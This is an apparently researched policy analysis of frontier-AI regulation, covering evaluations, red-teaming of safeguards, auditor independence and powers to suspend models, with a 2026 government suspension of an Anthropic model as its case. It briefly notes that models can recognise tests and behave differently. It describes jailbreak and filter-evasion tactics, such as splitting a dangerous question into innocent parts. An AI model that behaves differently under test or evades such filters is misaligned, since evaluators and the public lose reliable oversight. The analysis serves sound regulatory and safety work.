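Written exams and practical exercises provide the cheapest evidence, and an agency can run them in days. They are most useful when a model does badly. If it can't solve basic laboratory problems even with good tools, a large budget and no refusals, it is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and the regulator doesn't need to establish whether its safeguards work. But fewer frontier models fail such exams each year, so this argument for safety applies to fewer of them.

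A high score is harder to interpret, because knowing the answers is only part of making a weapon. A low score can also mislead if the testers used poor instructions or stopped too early, and a developer that wants a low score has no reason to try harder. Models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. These weaknesses matter less if the law uses the exam only to screen for models that need slower, more expensive tests.

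### Attacks on safeguards

If a model has a dangerous ability, its safety depends on its safeguards, and the usual way to test them is to hire people to try to break them. Testers look especially for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question.

A clean test result may be only weak evidence that a system is secure, as Anthropic's experience shows. The company invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its filtering system, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless questions. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

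Later that year, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the group broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used known attacks rather than ones designed for the defence being tested.

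Safeguards are nevertheless getting better. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But its experts took more than 7 hours to find one for biological misuse in one model, compared with about 10 minutes in a model released six months earlier.

The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard would be a better legal measure than pass or fail, since a determined enough team will probably break any safeguard. A law could require that a safeguard withstand, say, 200 hours of attack by a team the regulator has chosen. The result would still depend on the team's skill. The regulator could partly correct for this by having the same team attack an older model whose weaknesses the regulator already knows, and discounting the team's result on the new model if it fails to find them.

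### Trials with novices

An uplift trial measures what people can do with the model, so it is closer to the harm that legislators care about. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. Each group had roughly ten people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the model raised scores.

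A better plan may not lead to better laboratory work, though. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus. Half could use AI models and the internet, and half only the internet. The trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

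The trial was too small to show whether planning trials exaggerate the danger. Sceptics can fairly cite it as evidence that they do, and supporters of strict rules can fairly reply that the range includes a more than twofold increase and that the models are now more than a year old. If 5% of novices succeed without help and a model doubles that to 10%, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories could train and supervise about 860 novices, and none could do it for every release.

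Laboratory trials therefore make poor release tests, but they could help regulators choose better ones. A government could pay for a large trial every year or two and see which cheaper tests best predicted which participants succeeded. If planning scores did not predict success, the regulator could stop relying on them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has long required safety cases for offshore oil platforms and military aircraft. The developer of a frontier model might argue that its filter stops most dangerous requests, that account monitoring catches most of the rest, and that the remaining risk is therefore below the legal limit.

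Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon. The filter misses 5% of them, which leaves 50, and account monitoring misses 10% of those, which leaves 5. This calculation assumes that someone who gets past the filter is no more likely than anyone else to get past the monitoring. But an attacker who splits a dangerous question into twenty innocent-looking ones may get past both, so as many as 50 people could get help. A safety case at least puts the assumption in writing, so a reviewer can challenge it.

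Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The contractor BAE Systems had recently helped prepare the plane's safety case. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the dangers that caused the fire.

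AI companies have begun to write safety cases. In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of its deployed models sabotaging the company's work was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. Such disagreement is useful, but it would leave a regulator with a problem, because a safety case has no score. Someone has to judge whether the argument is good enough, and the law can only specify who that is and which assumptions the developer must defend.

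### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Ordinary sampling can't show that a very rare failure is rare enough. Suppose a developer gives its model 3,000 independent tasks, chosen at random from the tasks customers normally set, and the model never breaks into a computer that it has no permission to enter. If the true chance of such a failure is p per task, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 tasks is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

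This equals 5% when p is about 0.001, so the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

If customers use the model 100 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the test can't show that. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about 300 million clean trials.

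| Trials with no failure | Failure rate still possible, with 95% confidence | Failures a day this would allow at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials, but attackers do not choose their requests at random. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once, and a clever attacker learns from each refusal. Anyone who finds a method that works can post it online, and the safeguard may then fail close to 100% of the time against people who copy it.

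A law should treat passing a test and failing one differently. Thousands of refusals show that a model's safeguards usually work, but a single confirmed case of the model giving a working recipe for a nerve agent proves that they can fail. After release, records of real use can supply millions more trials of a hosted model, provided that the developer notices the failures, but nobody collects such records for downloaded weights.

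### When developers test themselves

Any law would need developers' own tests to work, because developers have the best access to their models, the most computing power and many of the best specialists. They can also test a model while it is still training, when faults are easiest to fix.

A developer that tests its own model also wants to release it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its models, after allowing several months for an earlier one. A developer can also keep adjusting a test until it produces the result the developer wants, and an outsider who sees only the final report will not know.

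The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of a regulator relying on a manufacturer's staff. American law lets the FAA authorize an aircraft company's employees to check parts of a design on the agency's behalf, though the company still pays and manages them. The arrangement is understandable. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

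The system failed with MCAS, the software that pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond in about four seconds if MCAS switched on by mistake. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found that several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about that test but didn't tell the agency.

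They may have had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA also didn't realise how far Boeing had changed MCAS, which in its final version could activate based on a single sensor's reading.

After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and banned managers from interfering with their work. An AI law could copy both rules by requiring each developer to name the people responsible for its tests, letting them contact the regulator directly and making it illegal to punish them for doing so. The developer would have to report any change to the model or its safeguards after the tests, even one it considered minor. The regulator would need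 enough experts of its own to recognise which results mattered. The FAA had those experts for wings and engines, but it did not give MCAS the same attention.

Delegation can work, since American airliners became very safe under much the same system that failed with the 737 MAX. But decades of accidents had taught Boeing and the FAA what to look for in most parts of a plane. They had no such experience with MCAS, which was new, as is most of what matters in a frontier model.

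### Licensed private verifiers

A private verifier has no model of its own to sell, and it can pay specialists more than a government can. But without a legal right of access, it needs the developer's permission. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave it access, and only for six days.

The FRONTIER Act would give that right to the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that assess very large developers. The auditors who check whether large developers follow their own frameworks would need basic competence but no licence, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act also relies on IVOs.

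Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an organisation that wants a licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the organisation's tests and other methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will prescribe corrections and who will do the work. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular dangers may advise on the decision.

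A licensed IVO could ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. The developer could impose reasonable security rules, but the IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. This timing is valuable because a developer that saw the draft first could press for changes. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the IVO another seven to judge whether that is enough.

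If the IVO later learned something that undermined an earlier report, it would have seven days to tell both. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that misled the government about its methods, ignored its own plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO that verified an unsafe model can keep its licence if it had given a warning earlier. This gives IVOs a good reason to report problems, but perhaps also to hide the important ones among many trivial ones.

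The threat of revocation will be weak if there are few IVOs. Suppose three IVOs each serve two developers. If the Under Secretary revoked one licence, two developers would need a new verifier, and the other IVOs might not have the staff to take them on. The Under Secretary would therefore be tempted to issue a warning instead.

The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because no verifier could pay for the damage from a pandemic and no insurer would cover it. But complete immunity for carelessness goes too far. Congress could instead limit a careless IVO's liability to a few years of its fees, which would deter carelessness without making the work uninsurable.

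The timetable also has a gap, because very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on the market for IVOs, but it provides no substitute if that market fails to appear. A better rule would send government evaluators to any developer that had no verifier by a fixed date.

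### The auditors of Gujarat

The FRONTIER Act lets each very large developer choose its own IVO, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this is a serious mistake. Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire an outside auditor since the 1990s. Each factory picked and paid its auditor, as medical device manufacturers in Europe do with notified bodies.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning. In the second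 year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors often invented a number that would pass.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked during the same months for both factories that had hired them and factories the researchers had assigned to them. They reported truthfully on the assigned factories but kept misreporting the others. The false reports therefore came more from a system that rewarded them than from a shortage of honest auditors.

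The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

American proposals try to protect auditors' independence mainly by regulating how developers pay them. The FRONTIER Act bans payments that depend on the result of a large developer's yearly audit, as well as any financial interest between the auditor and the developer. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Anthropic has drafted a bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

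Such a ban would not have solved Gujarat's problem. A factory did not need a contract that rewarded a good report, because it could hire a different auditor the next year. Similarly, an IVO that earns $5 million a year from one developer could lose $25 million over five years by writing a harsh report, even if its contract did not tie its pay to the result. The White House accord, under which companies are to hire auditors by 31 December, has the same flaw.

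A law could follow the experiment more closely. The Commerce Department would assign each developer an IVO, change the assignment every two or three years, and pay all IVOs at fixed rates, using money from a fee on developers. It would also repeat some of the tests itself. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. A small amendment could make some of those checks random and compulsory.

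The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The comparison between smoke and AI is also imperfect. With only three verifiers, random assignment would be less effective, because each would expect to be assigned the same developers again. A technician can measure smoke with a probe, but two honest experts can disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would therefore work best for measurable results, such as a score on a hacking exercise or how many hours a filter withstood attack, which is another reason to give tests fixed conditions and a pass mark wherever possible.

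### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, would instead have public employees do the testing from inside the companies. Other industries already work this way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which proposes resident examiners for AI, cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons factories to watch the work, along with the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site and normally moves them within seven years so that they do not become too friendly with the people they inspect.

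A resident evaluator could see things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as an argument over a bad result, a test that the company quietly dropped or a change to the model the night before release. Government evaluators can also use classified information about weapons, which matters because a private verifier may not know which details would help an attacker. Khan agrees that the government has unique assets here but warns that sharing them requires security clearances and arrangements between agencies that do not exist in usable form. She also points out that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

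The main difficulty is finding enough people to run the tests. CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which would put the British budget at about $80 million. The British institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff.

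If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people. That would put eight evaluators in each of five companies, with nothing left for computing power, work at headquarters or checking private verifiers. CAISI would also have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the companies, which pay far more.

A mandatory test has little effect if the agency is too small to run it. Under the OpenAI proposal that Khan reviewed, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI could keep up. A developer could benefit from releasing models faster than the agency could test them. Singer and colleagues think California will also have to strengthen its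 system for evaluating models.

Public employees can also lack independence. An Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News in November 2026 found that CAISI had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

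Some people think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Critics fear officials might soften its findings to please the industry. They have a good point, because a White House that wants American companies to stay ahead has reasons to dislike bad test results, and outsiders can't check findings the center doesn't publish.

Congress could make interference harder by giving CAISI a permanent legal basis, a director with a fixed term and a duty to publish its results without dangerous details. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that came before the FRONTIER Act, would have formally established the center within the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. That alone would not have protected the center from interference, since it was already part of the department when the White House took an interest in it.

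Money is the easier problem to solve. A budget of $100 million would be ten times CAISI's present one and somewhat larger than the British institute's. If five very large developers split it equally, each would pay $20 million, about 0.6% of the $3.3 billion a year that a company must spend on AI development to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A fixed fee at that level could pay for resident evaluators at each company, random repeats of the private verifiers' tests and an occasional large laboratory trial. Hiring and training the evaluators would still take a year or two, so Congress would have to start funding them well before the duty to test took effect.

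## Powers to block, suspend or withdraw a model

Finding that a model is dangerous protects people only if someone can then keep it off the market or withdraw it. Congress has not passed a law that gives an official this power over AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless used a law written for exports to take a frontier model away from its users. That episode is a useful case for testing the bills that would create a proper procedure.

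### Nineteen days without Fable 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models before release. The Cato Institute notes that the order's text rules out interpreting it as a vetting or licensing regime.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

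At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

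The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

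The administration said it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts, and Fable was the same model behind a set of filters. The administration's best argument is that an official who hears three days after release that someone has got past the filters cannot tell within hours how much of that ability the bypass exposes. It is reasonable to suspend access while officials find out.

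The form and length of the suspension are harder to defend. A ban on foreign nationals would still have let an American criminal use the bypass, so it suited the reach of export law better than the danger. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked that claim in a few days.

Anthropic's statements show that the controls lasted 18 days, until 30 June, and that the public got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. News reports differ on how long the shutdown lasted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, but that fits only Mythos 5, which some American organisations could use again from 26 June.

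### What changed before the controls came off

Before the government lifted the controls, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, it is unclear why the public had to wait for the new filter.

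Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. It does not describe these promises as conditions for lifting the controls. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. His statement contains no criterion that the next developer could test a model against.

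The two sides also lacked a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It would score low on the first criterion and probably high on the third. A law that used such a scale should require a minimum score on the first criterion before counting the others, because a jailbreak that yields only harmless help is harmless however easy it is to use.

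OpenAI had to change its plans without receiving any order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request has no expiry date, and OpenAI could hardly appeal because there was no decision to challenge. OpenAI could have refused, but a directive might have followed, as one did after Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

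### Export law as a substitute for a release standard

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Commerce Department's directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer at Anthropic's office.

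It is doubtful whether using a hosted model is an export. The customer sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's computers. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not in itself an export. The government could reply that some answers contain controlled technology, which might be true of a working cyberweapon but not of a recipe or a history essay. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the controls before a court settled the question.

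Export law is also a poor basis for a release standard because it gives companies little protection and generally excludes published technology. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from the law companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, so a developer cannot simply ask a judge whether the decision was arbitrary. The exclusion for published technology means the government could not have used the export rules in the same way against weights that anyone can download.

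The Cato Institute says that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough, and it calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The evidence supports the first complaint, since the directive gave no details of the security concern and Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak by that evening.

Cato also argues that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had let the government test the model in the Fable case, so that case shows that cooperating didn't protect the company, not that refusing leads to retaliation. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. No public evidence proves that this dispute influenced the directive, but nobody can rule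 it out without written reasons.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes approval requirements like the FDA's. It still thinks one created by Congress would be better than the government's action against Anthropic, because the regulator would have to publish technical reasons and allow an appeal. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Both think Congress should write the rules, though they would want different ones.

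### Four powers that Congress could create

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. As with any licence, the developer has to persuade the regulator, and the model stays off the market if the regulator doesn't respond. Under the general law on federal agencies, a company can ask a court to overturn an arbitrary refusal or to order a decision that an agency has unreasonably delayed. A lawsuit over delay could easily last longer than the model's commercial life, so a licensing law needs its own deadline for the regulator's decision.

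The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a veto over model releases, but a compliant model could go ahead unless the Secretary used it. The bill's resident evaluators would make the Secretary less likely to fail to act for lack of information. According to Hashim and colleagues, the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, unlike most of the bill.

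Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. The bill as introduced set no score that a model had to reach, so one that performed very badly could still go on sale, although the results would make it hard for the developer to claim later that it had not been warned.

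Under the FRONTIER Act, a model can go on sale without permission, and the government has to justify any emergency order that takes it off the market.

For the first three bills, the table assumes the ordinary rules of American administrative law wherever a bill doesn't replace them.

| Power | Who has to prove what | If the regulator is silent | How long a block lasts | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
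| Approval (MONITOR Act) | Developer: the model qualifies | No release | Until approval | Court, after a refusal or unreasonable delay |
| Veto (SAFE AI Act) | Government: the release is unacceptably dangerous | A compliant model can go ahead | Until the government withdraws it | Court, after the decision |
| Compulsory testing (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developer: it took part in the tests | Probably release, if the developer has done all that officials asked | A bad score alone brings no block | Court, over whether the developer took part |
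| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Government: adequate evidence supports the order | The model stays available | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Official hearing first, court after a final order |

### When the evidence is inconclusive

The burden of proof matters less than it seems unless the law also specifies how much proof is enough. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm, and that blocking a safe one would cost the public $3 billion. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it is the better choice when

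p × 50 > (1 − p) × 3.

A model should stay off the market whenever p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 3/53, or about 5.7%. Suppose tests leave a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A government that has to prove the model is probably dangerous will lose, while a developer that has to prove it is probably safe will win, because the chance of safety is 90%. The model would be released under either rule, even though its risk is above the 5.7% threshold.

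Demanding near certainty from the developer would be the opposite mistake. No test can show that a catastrophic failure is that unlikely, so the developer could never release anything. A sensible law would divide the burden of proof. The developer has the model, the logs and the test results, so it should have to produce them, and the regulator should be able to assume the worst about anything the developer withholds. The government would then have to show that the remaining chance of catastrophic failure was above a stated level.

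The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. The Secretary of Commerce must show a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe but doesn't have to show that a catastrophe will probably happen, so a 10% chance could be enough. But the bill doesn't define "material" or say how much evidence is "adequate", and a hearing officer and a judge could easily interpret those words differently.

### When the regulator misses its deadline

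The OpenAI proposal that Khan reviewed would let a developer release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. This would keep a slow agency from blocking the whole industry, but some models would go on sale untested.

Suppose developers submit three models a month and the agency can evaluate two. If developers may release a model when the agency doesn't respond in time, 12 of the year's 36 models are released without an evaluation, and a developer with something to hide can submit its model when the agency is busiest. If developers must wait for a response, all 36 models eventually get an evaluation, but 12 are still in the queue at the end of the year, and a newly submitted model has to wait six months.

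Neither result is acceptable, and more staff would solve most of the problem. Until the agency has them, the default could depend on a quick screening test. Models that showed no dangerous ability could go on sale when the deadline passed, while the rest would have to wait for the agency, which would evaluate them ahead of other models. If a quarter of the models had to wait, the agency would have nine to evaluate in a year and the capacity for 24, so even these models would seldom wait long.

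### The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to everyone or only to certain users, uses or means of access. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

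The Secretary would start with a provisional order. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it.

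A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last 90 days, and explain it in writing. The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after making a new finding based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals.

If Commerce had used this procedure on 12 June, the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. Anthropic could have asked on 13 June for a hearing and waited until 13 July for the result. The developer can sue only after a final order, except on constitutional grounds, so the 19-day shutdown would have ended before a judge could assess the evidence.

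Anthropic would still have been better off, because Commerce would have had to describe in its order the danger and the conditions for ending the restriction. Commerce could also have acted only on a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. A few minor software flaws that older models could find would be very unlikely to meet that definition.

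The delay is a weakness, but the Constitution does not always require a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous strip mine immediately. Officials had to answer mine owners' requests for temporary relief within five days. Congress could copy that deadline for AI. Five days would be enough to check whether older models could do the same thing, which was the main factual question in the Fable case.

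The bill also tries to prevent a repeat of the June directive by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could call the danger an ordinary national security risk and argue that export law was still available. The government would then have more freedom to act against a smaller danger than a larger one. Congress should extend the clause to any restriction based on what a model can do. The revised version keeps a blocking power, so it should be checked for the same flaw.

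### Orders that a company can carry out

An order limited to certain users works only if the developer can tell them apart from everyone else. The directive of 12 June formally covered foreign nationals, but hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't identify which users were foreign nationals. Commerce could have given the company a few days to set up nationality checks, but the supposed danger would have continued in the meantime.

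A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

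The ability to slow or restrict a model would have been more useful in June than only being able to shut it down completely. If Anthropic had been able to turn off only the features used to analyse code, Commerce could have ordered that without affecting people who used Fable for tax advice. A law could require developers of hosted models to prepare such partial shutdowns and rehearse them once a year.

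### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

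The damage thresholds are much like the FRONTIER Act's, but the procedure is very different. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make its own detailed case, even if an independent evaluator had already found the danger. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator.

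The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thinks the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

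An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that the company had advocated since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems, but he did not abandon the idea that a judge should decide.

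Requiring the government to go to court to block a model is a better idea than its critics allow. An independent judge would have asked for evidence on 12 June, and judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. American merger law also makes the government go to court to stop a deal, but companies must notify the government of a large merger and normally wait 30 days before completing it, which gives officials time to prepare a case. A court procedure for AI would need a similar waiting period before releases, and Commerce would need the power to impose a short suspension by itself while the judge considered the evidence.

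The instruction to the court is one-sided and hard to justify. A judge who must consider a developer's lost revenue should also have to consider the deaths the model might cause.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a middle course discussed by Senate negotiators. A draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would let the government block certain models, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The government would act first, as under the FRONTIER Act, but the extent of its power was still under discussion in September.

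### Registration in China

China's registration rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every general chatbot. A provider has to go through several steps:

1. It tests its service against a national standard and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling data.
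3. Provincial officials check the documents and try the service themselves.
4. The national office reviews the application, may run more tests, and adds the service to its public register.
5. The provider launches the service and displays its registration details.

An app that only connects to a model already on the register goes through a simpler local procedure.

The agency had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. It registered nearly one service per working day in 2024, so a government can run an approval system on a large scale. An American licence for frontier models would cover far fewer.

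The 2024 standard behind the security assessment sets pass marks, which American proposals mostly lack. The provider must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them for the test, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The 5% limit is worth copying because a developer under pressure from a regulator can always make its model look safer by having it refuse more questions.

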